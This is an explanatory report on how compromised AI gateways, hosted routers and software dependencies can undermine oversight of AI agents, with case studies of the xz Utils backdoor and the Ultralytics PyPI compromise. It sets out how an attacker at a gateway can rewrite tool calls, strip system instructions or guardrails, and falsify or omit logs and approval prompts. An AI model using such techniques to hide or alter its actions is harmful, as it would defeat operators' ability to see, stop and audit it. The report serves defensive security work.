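# Compromised AI gateways and software dependencies: can oversight survive them?

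## What sits between an application and a model, and what oversight passes through it

An AI gateway is a program that sits between an application and the companies that run AI models. The application sends each request to the gateway, which forwards it to a model and returns the answer. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, trace the demand for gateways to companies that use several models and would rather deal with one interface, one set of keys and one bill than with separate ones for each provider. Some organisations run a gateway on their own servers. Others use a hosted router, a gateway that somebody else runs as a service.

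Prompts and answers all pass through the gateway, so organisations also put their filters, logs, spending limits and access controls there. These tools give people oversight, meaning the ability to see what a model received and what it did, notice when something is wrong, and stop it. But an attacker who takes over the gateway, or who gets hostile code into the software that connects to it, may control both the traffic and the tools for watching it.

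Many applications allow for such an intermediary. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked at the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, a hosted router. A custom address for the model made sense for 25 of them, all interactive agents or front ends, and 23 of those let users supply their own key or address. An agent is a program that lets a model take actions, such as running commands on a developer's computer, so tampering with the model's answer can change what the agent does.

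### One request, there and back

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent builds a request containing the developer's message, a list of tools the model may ask to use, the system instructions (standing rules that the application's operator sets), and the whole conversation so far. Most models keep no memory between requests, as Lin and colleagues point out, so the application must resend the conversation each time. A single request late in a long session can therefore hold hours of work, including file contents and any passwords in them.

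The agent passes this request to a software development kit, or SDK, a library inside the application that handles network communication. The SDK attaches a key and sends the request to an address. To put a gateway in the path, the developer changes the address and the key. The client code can stay the same, according to the documentation of LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that offers one interface to more than 100 providers. The SDK is a dependency, an outside package that the program installs and runs, and it usually depends on other packages.

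LiteLLM's *Life of a Request* describes what happens at the gateway:

1. The gateway checks the key. This is a "virtual" key that the gateway itself issued, and the gateway looks for it first in a cache and then in a database. It also checks that the key has money left in its budget.
2. It checks how many requests the server, the key, the user and the team have recently made, and refuses any that exceed their limits.
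3. It picks one of the available copies of the requested model. If the call fails it tries another copy, and if those fail too it can fall back to a different model.
4. It translates the request into the provider's format and sends it on.

In the last step, the gateway uses the organisation's real provider key, which developers never need to hold. Even an uncompromised gateway sometimes uses a model other than the one the application requested, because its operator configured the fallback in the third step. A change of model is therefore weak evidence of tampering unless the overseer knows the configuration.

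The provider runs the model and sends back a response. Luo and colleagues divide an agent's response into natural-language text, which the developer reads, and structured fields, which the agent carries out. Those fields include tool calls, instructions such as "run this command" or "edit this file". The agent's next action depends on the tool call and not on the text around it, so the developer might read a sensible explanation of a bug fix while the agent applies a different change.

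The gateway converts the response into the format that the application expects and returns it. LiteLLM records the spending and sends out its logs only afterward, as background tasks. This is a reasonable choice because slow database writes don't delay the response, but it also means the agent may act on an answer before any record of it exists.

### Why encryption stops at the gateway

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption that protects ordinary web traffic, protects data between the application and the gateway and between the gateway and the provider, but not inside the gateway. The internet standard *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny) explains that TLS guarantees the integrity of a message only over a single connection, while the path between two programs may consist of several. A gateway creates this situation because it ends the application's encrypted session,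 reads the request, and opens a separate encrypted session to the provider. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the full exchange exists inside the gateway as readable text for as long as the request lasts.

The gateway has to read a request to see which model it is for, apply filters and translate it. It can do this without breaking any encryption because the user gave it access by pointing the application at it. An ordinary eavesdropper on the network would need to forge a certificate or defeat the cipher.

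Organisations often want a place where they can read their own traffic. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, writes that enterprise security staff rely on this visibility to protect data and meet legal requirements, and that the newest version of TLS can interfere with it. Encrypting everything from the application through to the model would prevent the gateway's filters from inspecting the traffic, as well as any attacker there from reading it.

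A gateway that can read messages can also rewrite them, which is a more serious problem. Users who choose a gateway agree to let it see their messages, but Luo and colleagues argue that they never agree to let it change what their agents do. Nothing in the current system enforces that limit. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) reports that no provider enforces cryptographic integrity between the application and the model. An agent that receives an answer through a gateway therefore cannot tell whether it is exactly what the provider sent.

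### The oversight that depends on the gateway

Anthropic recommends running its coding agent, Claude Code, through a gateway as a way to keep authentication, usage tracking, budgets and audit logging in one place. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, offers its own gateway for much the same purposes. Anthropic warns that it does not endorse, maintain or audit third-party gateway products, so an organisation that installs one has to check for itself that it is sound.

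Each oversight tool fails in its own way when someone tampers with what it receives.

**System instructions.** Some gateways add their own instructions. WSO2, a software vendor, describes placing security instructions before the prompt to separate the operator's trusted rules from the user's untrusted text. If the gateway omits these instructions or somebody alters them, the model runs with missing or changed rules. The application's own copy of the instructions still looks correct because the change happens after the request leaves the application.

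A **guardrail** is a filter that checks prompts or responses and can block them, for instance to keep personal data from reaching a provider. It can check only the text it receives, so it misses any change made after the check. False input can also make it block harmless work or allow something harmful. If someone removes the guardrail, the overseer sees no blocked requests, just as they would if nothing had needed blocking.

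Missing log entries may prompt someone to investigate, but false ones are worse because they mislead whoever does. Some gaps are deliberate. For example, LiteLLM lets an administrator turn off logging for a whole team as a privacy measure. According to LiteLLM's *Enterprise Features*, the gateway can also record changes to teams and keys, but only if the operator turns this on. Without that record, an organisation may be unable to find out who turned off the logging.

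**Monitoring.** CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners recommend continuous monitoring in their guidance on AI agents. The trade publication TechInformed reports that the guidance covers prompts, tool calls, use of memory, internal reasoning, decisions and actions. This breadth is useful because a monitor that gets its data only from the gateway will have the same errors and omissions as that data, while one that also records actions on the developer's machine can compare the two records and find commands that appear in only one.

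**Human approval.** Many agents can ask a person for approval before they run a command. If an attacker has rewritten the command at the gateway, the person approves an action the model never produced. Showing the full command helps against crude changes, but less against a careful attacker, who can also rewrite the explanation to match. If the approval request never arrives, the outcome depends on whether the agent waits or proceeds by default.

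**Budgets.** A spending limit relies on counts of tokens, the fragments of text by which providers charge. If the count is too low, a runaway agent can carry on past its limit, and if the count is missing, the limit can't be enforced. A count that is too high stops legitimate work or inflates the bill.

**Cutting off access.** Anthropic advises giving each developer a separate gateway key, so that an organisation can revoke one person's access without affecting the others. This works as long as the gateway checks keys correctly. But a thief who copies the provider key from the gateway can use it to reach the provider directly, and the organisation then has to cancel that key with the provider.

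### Three positions for an attacker

An attacker's reach depends on where the hostile code or the dishonest operator sits.

Compromised code can run inside the application's own process. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes the usual routes: a package whose name closely resembles a popular one, a maintainer's stolen account, or a malicious update to a trusted package. A dependency can do damage even without an attacker. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) cites a fault in open-source software behind ChatGPT that exposed users' names, email addresses and payment details. Hostile code in the application reads prompts before the SDK encrypts them and answers after the SDK decrypts them. It can usually read whatever files and keys the application can. The organisation's gateway may still hold an accurate log of everything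 that passed through it, but the code can also open its own connection that bypasses the gateway.

An attacker who controls the organisation's gateway server sees the traffic of every application that uses it and gets the provider keys. The attacker can also change guardrails, budgets and the gateway's own logs. The organisation still owns the server, so it can disconnect it and examine the disk. It can also consult any copies of the logs that it had already sent elsewhere.

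These two positions can overlap, because a gateway is itself an application that installs packages. The LiteLLM gateway calls providers through LiteLLM's Python SDK, which developers can also install by itself. A hostile version of that package could run inside a single application or on a gateway server that handles a whole company's traffic.

The owner of a hosted router can see the same traffic as an intruder on a company's gateway without breaking in, and the customer has no server to inspect. Lin and colleagues built a testing tool, GateScope, to find out how much a customer can learn from outside. It sends mathematics problems, graduate-level science questions, questions about events between 2021 and 2025, and geographical puzzles, and requires each answer in a fixed format with numbered reasoning steps. It extracts features from the answers, such as correctness and the number and length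 of the steps. A separate classifier for each model then tests whether the answers fit that model. The researchers did not simply ask the model its name, because a hidden instruction can fake the reply.

GateScope also holds a 25-turn conversation. It gives the model an identity and a user's preference, changes the subject, updates the preference, changes the subject again, and at the end asks for both facts. A router that silently drops the early part of the conversation may fail this test. For billing, the tool computes what each request should have cost:

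expected cost = (input tokens − cached tokens) × input price + cached tokens × cached price + output tokens × output price

Cached tokens are input that the provider has processed recently and often charges less for. The researchers compared this sum with the actual charge. Finally, they timed the responses, though they treat delays as weak evidence because delays have many innocent causes.

Across ten commercial services they found substituted models, worse memory of earlier conversation, and charges that differed from the published prices. This is good evidence that customers cannot simply trust what operators say about their routers, but it doesn't show that the operators meant to attack anyone, since sending requests to a cheaper model saves money. Xie and colleagues note that an auditor with a limited set of test questions can miss a router that misbehaves only under chosen conditions.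 The tests may also miss a router that only copies its customers' secrets, because its answers can be perfect.

| Attacker's position | Can read | Can change | Can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code inside the application | That application's prompts, answers and keys, and files within its reach | Requests before they leave; answers before the agent acts on them | Local records, and connections that bypass the gateway |
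| Control of the organisation's gateway | Traffic from every application that uses the gateway; provider keys | Instructions, answers, tool calls, guardrails and budgets | Entries in the gateway's own logs, but not copies already out of its reach |
| Ownership of a hosted router | All customers' traffic, with any secrets in it | Instructions, answers, tool calls, the choice of model and the reported usage | Almost everything inside the service |

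### Hashes and signatures

Several defences against these attackers rest on two tools from cryptography. The first is the hash, a short string that a fixed formula computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and in practice any change gives a different one. Under SHA-256, a widely used formula, the hash of the word "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. If a developer publishes a package along with its hash, and an attacker swaps the file, anyone who recomputes the hash will find that it doesn't match the published one.

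The attacker could also swap the published hash, and a signature helps guard against this. The developer keeps a private key secret and gives everyone a matching public key. The developer signs the package's hash with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. An attacker can compute the hash of a hostile file but cannot produce the developer's signature on that hash.

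A valid signature shows only that the holder of a particular key approved exactly these bytes. If a thief has the key, or if hostile code enters the package before the developer signs it, a dangerous package will still pass the check.

Two further measures are meant to narrow this gap. Build provenance is a signed statement that identifies the source code a file was built from and the release pipeline that produced it, which is the automated process that builds, signs and publishes a new version. A reproducible build gives identical bytes whenever anyone repeats it from the same source and instructions, so outsiders can check the published file themselves.

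Signing live traffic is harder than signing a package because web standards allow intermediaries to alter messages in harmless ways, and any such change invalidates a signature over the raw bytes. Backman and colleagues handle this by letting the signer choose which parts of a message to cover and putting those parts into a standard form before signing. Luo and colleagues object that these signatures still break when honest gateways reformat tool calls, as they routinely do.

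### How to tell whether oversight has survived

Oversight after a compromise depends on whether people can still see what the application actually sent and what the model actually returned, notice that something has changed, stop it, and afterwards reconstruct what happened.

In a single incident, some kinds of oversight can survive while others fail. A router's customer might notice a substituted model but be unable to see the original traffic. A company might shut down a hijacked gateway within the hour but lack the records to tell whose prompts leaked. Partial oversight like this is still useful, though it leaves some questions unanswered.

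Reconstruction is the most demanding of these tests. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) lists the usual requirements for an audit trail. Each entry should identify the agent, the person who authorised the action, the data involved, the operation, and the outcome of any policy check. The system should write the entry when the event happens, with a trustworthy timestamp, and any later change, deletion or gap should be detectable. NIST's catalogue of security controls also calls for separation of duties and for protection of audit records against unauthorised change, and the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to support automatic logging throughout their lifetime.

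A log that the gateway both writes and stores does badly on this test, since whoever controls the gateway controls the log. Vendors' descriptions need careful reading for the same reason. WSO2 advertises an "immutable audit trail", but immutability doesn't ensure that the entries are true or that every event was recorded. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* rightly treats completeness as a separate question, since a compromised gateway can omit an event and never need to delete it.

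An account of an incident also has to cover which defences the victims already had and how the problem was found. Other organisations can copy a routine check that detected it. But if an engineer came across the problem while looking into something else, the existing defences had missed it, and a similar attack could still be running elsewhere.

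## The xz Utils backdoor of 2024 and what reproducible builds can show

A signature gives no protection when the attacker holds the signing key, as happened in 2024 with xz Utils, a set of free compression tools that Linux distributions use widely. The attack did not involve AI, but a gateway server also runs packages that strangers wrote and signed. The case shows which checks could catch hostile code in such a package and which would miss it.

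### A trusted maintainer's backdoor

*How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) describes a three-year infiltration by an attacker who used the name Jia Tan. In a passage that OSnews quotes, Malka recounts how Jia Tan won the maintainer's trust and gained permission to change the project's repository, the public store of its source code. Jia Tan then added the backdoor piece by piece among legitimate contributions.

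According to Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024), the backdoor reached users in version 5.6.0 from late February 2024 and in version 5.6.1 from 9 March. In *xz backdoor*, the project's original maintainer, Lasse Collin (Larhzu), confirms that Jia Tan created and signed the release archives for both versions, so anyone who checked the signatures would have found nothing wrong.

Andres Freund, a database developer, found the problem on machines running a development version of Debian, a Linux distribution. Remote logins were using too much processor time, and a tool for finding memory faults was reporting errors. Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that a login attempt that used to take 0.299 seconds took 0.807 seconds with the new library installed. Freund first suspected Debian's package, then traced the fault to the original xz release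 and published the finding on 29 March 2024. Few distributions had adopted the two versions by then, and most of those had done so only in pre-release editions. Collin's project issued clean releases on 29 May.

Malka writes that the backdoor let attackers run their own code on affected machines, and credits its discovery to Freund's diligence and perhaps to luck. No routine check had detected the backdoor. If it had been half a second faster, it might well have reached the stable versions that most servers run.

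### How a reproducible build works

People can read a program's source code, but most of them install a compiled version that somebody else built. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, says that nobody really knows whether the two correspond, including those who do the building. A reproducible build lets outsiders check, in five steps:

1. The distributor states exactly which source files went into the package.
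2. The distributor records the tools and environment, including the version of each tool. Debian keeps this in a file that accompanies the package.
3. The builders remove accidental variation. Many build tools write the current time into their output, for example, so the builders set a fixed time instead.
4. Independent parties repeat the build on their own machines.
5. They compute the hash of the result and compare it with the hash of the published package.

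Suppose an attacker takes over Debian's build machine and inserts hostile code during compilation, and three unrelated groups then rebuild the package from the same source. Their hashes match each other but not Debian's, which exposes the tampering. If all four hashes match, the published package almost certainly came from the stated source, and nobody altered it during or after the build.

A rebuild can match a compromised build if an attacker also controls the rebuilders, which becomes harder as their number grows. But adding rebuilders doesn't help if they all use the same compromised tools. Muto and Suzaki, whose work is summarised in the Reproducible Builds project's June report (2026), point out that a rebuild can repeat a compromised build without anyone detecting it. A match also doesn't show whether the source is safe because, as Levsen notes, insecure software is still insecure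 when it builds reproducibly.

A mismatch shows only that two builds differed, and the reason is usually innocent. Levsen lists timestamps as by far the most common cause, followed by the names of the folders where the build took place, and adds that there might be backdoors among the rest. An investigator can look for the cause with diffoscope, a tool that displays the differences between two files. This is practical when mismatches are rare, but when half of all packages fail to match, a malicious difference is easy to overlook.

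### Why a rebuild would have reproduced the backdoor

When a developer publishes a release, GitHub automatically packs the repository's files into an archive. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) explains that C developers often make a second archive by hand, with slightly modified source code, and upload that too. Distributions often build from the handmade archive.

Freund found that one part of the xz backdoor was only in the archives made by hand, not in the ones GitHub generates automatically. Much of the rest of the backdoor was in the public repository, but Collin says it was harmless without that part.

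Debian had used the handmade archive as its source, so an independent rebuilder would have started from the same archive, produced the same backdoored library, and gotten a matching hash. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* also concludes that reproducibility doesn't help if the build starts from a compromised archive.

A different comparison, between the archive and the repository, would have revealed the extra code. The two checks cover different places where an attacker might act:

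| Where the hostile code enters | Rebuilding from the archive | Comparing the archive with the repository |
|---|---|---|
| During the build, or in the finished package | Hashes differ | No difference |
| In the release archive only | Hashes match | Files differ |
| In the public repository | Hashes match | No difference |

If the public source is malicious, both checks pass, and somebody has to read the code and recognise the danger. The xz case is not reassuring, because much of the backdoor was already public and nobody raised the alarm until Freund investigated the slow logins.

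### Comparing release archives with public source

To compare a release with its repository, an auditor finds the exact version of the repository that the developer made the release from, lists every file that differs, and explains each difference. Finding the version and explaining the differences can both be hard.

Legitimate release archives often differ from their repositories. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* (2025) attributes most differences to tool-generated files and copies of other projects' code, and notes that both are common. It considers two remedies. Distributions could refuse to build from archives that differ from the repository, or developers could publish a recipe that others can run to derive the archive from the repository. Some projects already take the second approach. According to *Debian Taco*, a checking project re-creates the release archives of Libidn2, InetUtils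 and several other packages from source every week.

Finding the right version of the repository can be hard because the tags developers usually use to mark releases can be missing or wrong. Li, Jiang and colleagues tested 2,984 Python packages, and Reproducible Builds gave their results in its July 2026 report. Relying on tags failed for 15% of the packages, which left auditors with more than 10.3 million changes to review. The researchers' tool, VCAligner, matches the contents of files and reduced this to under 65,000. Build provenance can also help because it records the source version.

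*How NixOS could have detected the XZ supply-chain attack* (Malka, 2025) proposes a way to avoid examining the differences one by one. It suggests that NixOS, another Linux distribution, build a package from the usual archive, build it again from an archive from an independent source, and check that the results are identical. Ideally, harmless differences, such as a changed manual page, would not affect the comparison because they don't change the compiled program. This is a clever use of reproducibility, but it could have missed the backdoor. Freund found that the xz code took effect only in certain kinds of build, so a test under other conditions could have produced two identical, clean programs while users elsewhere received the backdoor.

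In March 2026, Reproducible Builds reported the launch of Debaudit, a service by Lucas Nussbaum that audits Debian's source packages before compilation. Two months earlier, in the mailing-list thread *Include git commit id and git tree id*, Nussbaum (2026) reported that 22,016 packages in Debian's development version, or 57%, had a source archive identical to the one the original developers published. About a third of those archives also recorded which version of the repository they came from. According to a reply in the same thread, about 8% of packages could not be shown to match the developers' archive, and a separate check had yet to trace some 7,000 packages to a repository.

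The xz archive in Debian would have passed a comparison with the developers' archive, because the developers' archive was itself compromised. Only a comparison with the public repository can detect this kind of attack.

### Debian's progress

Debian has gone from encouraging reproducible packages to requiring them. On 10 May 2026, Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian would no longer admit new packages to "testing", the branch that becomes the next release, if rebuilders couldn't reproduce them. The same applies to existing packages that used to be reproducible and no longer are. In a follow-up, Gevers said that maintainers could ask for exceptions. Older packages that have never been reproducible can stay for now.

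Levsen's figures from the same week cover packages for amd64, the usual type of server processor. Rebuilders obtained identical bytes for 97.2% of packages in the coming release and 95.6% in the current stable one. The rate for security updates to the stable release was only 82.7%. That group was small, with 15 failing sources, but administrators install security updates in a hurry.

Reproducible Builds' test page for the coming release gives a slightly lower figure, 95.4%, because it uses a stricter test that deliberately varies the build conditions to expose hidden weaknesses. Gevers argues that users should care more about the other test, which repeats Debian's original build as closely as possible to check whether anyone can reproduce the files that users install.

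Anyone can run a rebuilding service with the free program rebuilderd. Levsen counted five or six such services for Debian, about five for Arch Linux and one for Fedora, and asked for more, since users would otherwise have to trust Levsen alone. But a match only helps users if their computers act on it. Reproducible Builds' June report describes a demonstration, repro-threshold, that asks two independent rebuilders for signed confirmation before Debian installs a package. If they can't confirm the package and everything it depends on, the installation stops. This would prevent some attacks that a public list of mismatches could only reveal afterwards.

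### PyPI and npm lag behind

A gateway's operating system may come from Debian, but the gateway itself often comes from PyPI or npm, where rebuilding is much less reliable. Debian builds packages on its own machines and records the build process. PyPI and npm accept finished files that maintainers have built on any machine, and keep no authoritative record of how they were built.

*Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes reproducible builds from verifiable ones. A build is verifiable only if an outsider can start from the published package, find the source, environment and instructions that produced it, and repeat the build. The researchers sampled 34,005 packages from four registries and tried to rebuild the latest version of each, as of May 2026, automatically from information that the registries expose or link to. They counted a rebuild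 as a match if any remaining differences were on a fixed list of harmless ones, such as timestamps and certain descriptive fields.

*No Snake Oil* (Dietrich, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead studied 12,180 popular PyPI releases using two existing rebuilding tools, Macaron and Google's OSS Rebuild. The table shows its strict results, taken from Reproducible Builds' July report, beside Solarin and colleagues' results for packages without build provenance.

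| Packages | What counts as a match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Popular PyPI releases, Macaron | Identical bytes | 15.4% of rebuilds |
| Popular PyPI releases, OSS Rebuild | Identical bytes | 19.1% of rebuilds |
| PyPI sample, Solarin and colleagues | Harmless differences allowed | 64.6% of completed rebuilds, about 32% of all attempts |
| npm sample, Solarin and colleagues | Harmless differences allowed | 52.9% of completed rebuilds, about 27% of all attempts |

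The strict figures make PyPI look worse than it is. Dietrich and colleagues wrote a tool that ignores differences that don't affect the program, and it accepted 60.2% of the Macaron rebuilds and 78.9% of the OSS Rebuild ones whose source files corresponded. The figures from Solarin and colleagues leave out packages with no public repository to start from, which make up between 14.7% and 42.4% of packages, depending on the registry. These figures may therefore make the registries as a whole look better than they are.

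About half of the attempts to rebuild packages without provenance never reached a comparison, most often because the researchers couldn't identify the right source version. They therefore used packages with provenance to study why completed rebuilds differ from the published files, and traced the causes in 134 of them. Three causes accounted for 61% of the total: different versions of the build tools, changes that the release pipeline made to the source, and files that the pipeline generated. The last two complicate security checks, because a file that appears in the published package but not in the repository is usually routine, but an attacker's addition would look the same.

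Google runs OSS Rebuild, a public service for popular packages. In a trial by Solarin and colleagues on 600 widely used packages from PyPI, npm and the Rust language's registry, it verified 26%, while the researchers' own system verified 55%. Both systems failed to verify the same 39%. A company that refused every unverified package would struggle to run much software. It could more realistically demand a verified build for a few critical packages, such as its gateway, and press their maintainers to record the build tools and source version.

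### Is it worth the cost?

Reproducible builds take a great deal of work. Levsen counts 4,347 reproducibility bugs fixed over 12 years in Debian alone. Tavis Ormandy, a security researcher at Google, argued in a 2020 essay that the benefit was too small. Lepiller (2020) shared the essay on the project's mailing list in *You don't need reproducible builds*. A malicious vendor that supplies both the source and the finished program can hide a flaw in the source, and the rebuilt program will contain the same flaw. Users would also have to decide what to do when rebuilders stopped working or disagreed with the vendor.

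A reply on the list conceded that reproducible builds can't protect against deliberate flaws in the source, but objected that Ormandy was thinking of proprietary software. In a Linux distribution, the people who write a program usually aren't the ones who distribute it, and users can get the source without going through the distributor. Rebuilding the program then protects them if an attacker has compromised the distributor's machines or staff. Not every user has to rebuild it, because a handful of independent rebuilders can warn everyone else.

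The reply is convincing for Debian but weaker for PyPI and npm, where the same maintainers often write the source and upload the finished package, much like Ormandy's vendor. Rebuilding is still useful there because someone who steals a publishing password can upload a hostile package without changing the public repository. To pass a comparison with the repository, the attacker would have to add the hostile code to it, where other people can read it.

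## The Ultralytics compromise of 2024 and what build provenance can show

Outsiders still can't rebuild many PyPI and npm packages, so both registries also offer an easier check called build provenance, a signed statement about the build that users can read instead of repeating the build. According to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), npm introduced these statements in 2023. PyPI (2024) announced its own version, called attestations, on 14 November 2024.

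Three weeks later, an attack on Ultralytics, a popular Python package for computer vision, tested the idea. The attacker published two malicious versions with valid attestations through the project's real pipeline, then used a stolen credential to publish two more without attestations. Because all four were releases of the same package, only a few days apart, the case shows unusually clearly what provenance can and can't detect.

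### How a pipeline proves where a package came from

A project that publishes automatically has traditionally stored a long-lived password, called an API token, with its code-hosting service. Anyone who copies the token can publish until somebody cancels it. The newer system replaces it in four steps, described here for a pipeline that runs on GitHub:

1. **Trusted publishing.** The maintainer tells PyPI once which repository may publish the package, and which workflow, meaning the file of instructions that the pipeline follows. Each time the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a short-lived identity token, and PyPI accepts this in place of a password.
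2. **A signing certificate.** The workflow also proves its identity to Sigstore, a free public signing service. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a fresh signing key to the repository, the workflow file and the branch or tag. The certificate soon expires, so maintainers have no long-term key to lose, an advantage that Trail of Bits' *Are we PEP 740 yet?* emphasises.
3. **A public log.** Sigstore enters the signature in a log that anyone can search. The time of the entry shows that the workflow signed while its certificate was still valid.
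4. **The attestation.** This is the signed statement itself. It contains the hash of the package file, and PyPI checks it when the file arrives.

Unlike Jia Tan's signatures on the xz archives, the signature belongs to a workflow rather than a person. Maintainers have little extra work to do because, according to Sigstore, projects that use trusted publishing with PyPI's official upload tool for GitHub produce attestations by default.

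To verify a package, an installer recomputes the file's hash, checks the signature and certificate, finds the log entry, and compares the repository and workflow with the ones it expects. That comparison is easy to neglect, but a valid attestation means little without it, because attackers can get valid provenance for a package they build in their own repository.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but not in NIST's newer post-quantum standards. They did not name the algorithms, so it is not publicly known whether the weaknesses affect package signing.

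### Four malicious versions

Ultralytics had about 60 million downloads at the time, according to the security company ReversingLabs. Nesbitt (2026) explains that the project's automated system ran code from a change that an outside attacker had proposed. This code planted altered files in a cache that the project's workflows share to save time. The release workflow later used the cache and built a cryptocurrency miner into the package. Ultralytics had fixed the underlying weakness in August 2024, but reintroduced it ten days after publishing the security advisory.

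According to PyPI's internal logs, which appear in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024), version 8.3.41 appeared on the evening of 4 December and stayed up for about 12 hours. Version 8.3.42 appeared three and a half hours after 8.3.41 was removed and stayed up for one hour. Users raised the alarm. One noticed that the code on PyPI differed from the code on GitHub, and another saw processor use jump to 100% after updating. Nobody was checking attestations, and checking them would not have revealed the compromise.

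On 7 December the attacker uploaded versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 directly, using an API token. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) suggests that the token may have dated from before the project adopted trusted publishing. Ultralytics had never revoked the token, and PyPI lets projects use API tokens alongside trusted publishing because trusted publishing doesn't work on every platform.

Accounts differ on whether versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 were published with an API token. Nesbitt writes that the workflow used a stored token for these versions as well, but PyPI concluded from the attestations and Sigstore's log that they came through the workflow without one. William Woodruff of Trail of Bits, the security company that helped build PyPI's system, found valid attestations for every file in both versions. The attestations and log are stronger evidence than Nesbitt's later summary.

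The attestations showed investigators that the hostile code in 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 had entered either through the public source or during the build, which ruled out a direct upload with a stolen password. They also identified the exact source version and the signing time, which helped confirm that the attacker had poisoned the cache. For 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, the lack of attestations and of any matching activity in the repository suggested that the attacker had uploaded them with the token.

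Glenn Jocher, the chief executive of Ultralytics, said that the attack had "bypassed PyPI provenance signing". Woodruff objected that the workflow had produced valid attestations and PyPI had correctly verified them. Woodruff was right. The attestations for 8.3.41 were accurate because the file did come from the project's workflow. Provenance shows where a file was built, so a dangerous file can have a valid attestation if the project's own pipeline built it.

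### What a strict installer would have accepted

Suppose an installer had accepted Ultralytics only with an attestation from the project's own repository and release workflow. It would have accepted 8.3.41, including the miner, because the hash, signature and certificate would all have been valid, and the repository and workflow would have been the expected ones. It would have refused 8.3.45, which had no attestation. A more lenient installer that checked attestations only when they were present would have accepted all four versions, because an attacker can avoid that check by leaving the attestation out.

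An installer can also check a new version against the package's history. Since November 2025, pnpm, an alternative to npm's own installer, has had an optional setting that refuses a version with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier version had. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, replayed this rule on 12 past attacks that used stolen credentials, and it caught both Ultralytics 8.3.45 and 8.3.46. A variant that compared each version only with the one just before it caught 8.3.45 but missed 8.3.46, because 8.3.45 also lacked an attestation.

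| What the installer requires | 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 | 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 |
|---|---|---|
| The hash matches the one on PyPI | Accept | Accept |
| Any attestation present is valid | Accept | Accept |
| An attestation from the project's own workflow | Accept | Refuse |
| Evidence no weaker than for earlier versions | Accept | Refuse |
| The contents match the public source | Refuse | Refuse |
| The version is at least a day old | Refuse | Refuse |

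Only the last two rules would have stopped all four versions, and neither depends on provenance. Comparing the package with its source would have exposed the miner, which was never in the public repository. Solarin and colleagues found that provenance helps only slightly with this comparison, although it identifies the source version. When they rebuilt the same packages with and without the recorded provenance, using it raised the share they could verify by at most 3.6 percentage points. Some pipelines change the source after they start, for instance to update the version number, and the provenance then identifies the source as it was before the change.

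A strict one-day delay before installing new releases would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases that Santos-Grueiro studied, which stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. But the delay only helps if someone else finds the problem within that day, and it also holds up urgent security fixes. It wouldn't have helped with xz, where the backdoor went unnoticed for about a month.

### The trouble with refusing packages

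Strict rules also block legitimate releases. Santos-Grueiro turned on pnpm's rule and tried to install the latest versions of the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages. The installer blocked 16 of them, usually because of a dependency. Among 997 recently updated packages, it blocked 76.

Version 6.3.1 of the semver package caused 14 of the 16 failures. It was a security fix for an older series, and a maintainer had published it by hand, without provenance. Of the 4,516 public repositories Santos-Grueiro found with the rule turned on, 994 made an exception for this version.

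An installer can't reliably recognise such a fix, because an attack can look exactly like one. In March 2026 an attacker took over the account of the lead maintainer of axios, a widely used JavaScript package, and published version 0.30.4. The maintainers' own 0.30.3 came from the same account, and neither version had provenance. The account's email address had changed between the two versions, but an attacker could easily have left it alone.

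Checking the signer's identity raises a similar problem. The certificate includes the branch or tag, and projects often use a new tag for every release. An installer that required the whole identity to stay the same would have raised an alert for 75.8% of the packages with at least two signed releases. Ignoring the branch and tag reduced this to 13.9%. A practical rule is therefore to require the same repository and workflow but accept any tag.

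pnpm's rule can detect missing provenance only if earlier versions of the package had it, which was true of 17.5% of the npm packages that attackers compromised between April 2023 and September 2026. The estimate's 95% interval is wide, from 6.5% to 43.9%, because a few large campaigns account for many of the packages.

The rule caught 17 malicious releases in the replay, but attackers could also adapt to it, because it checks only whether evidence is present, not whose it is. They could have gotten 15 of those releases past the rule by adding evidence, such as provenance from a repository of their own. The two exceptions were the Ultralytics versions. An installer that required provenance from the project's own repository would be harder to bypass.

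### How many packages have provenance, and who checks it

Estimates of adoption vary widely because they count different things.

| What was counted | Share with provenance |
|---|---|
| The 360 most-downloaded PyPI packages, December 2024 (Gooding) | 9% |
| All uploads to PyPI in 2025 (PyPI) | 17% |
| Latest versions of packages on four registries, 2026 (Solarin and colleagues) | 2.0% to 6.6%, depending on the registry |
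| Popular npm packages with regular releases, 2026 (Santos-Grueiro) | 51.4% |
| Randomly chosen npm packages with regular releases, 2026 (Santos-Grueiro) | 25.9% |

The figure for uploads comes from PyPI (2025), which also reports that more than 50,000 projects use trusted publishing. Counting uploads gives a higher figure than counting packages because active projects upload often and are more likely to have modern pipelines, while registries also hold many packages that nobody has updated for years. For a company protecting a gateway, the share among its own dependencies matters more than these averages.

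Stored tokens remain common. Nesbitt examined about 56,000 repositories that use PyPI's official upload tool and found that only 22% had moved to trusted publishing. The repository for SQLAlchemy, a database library with 335 million downloads a month, was among those that hadn't. Switching also doesn't help against a thief who holds an old token that still works, as Ultralytics discovered.

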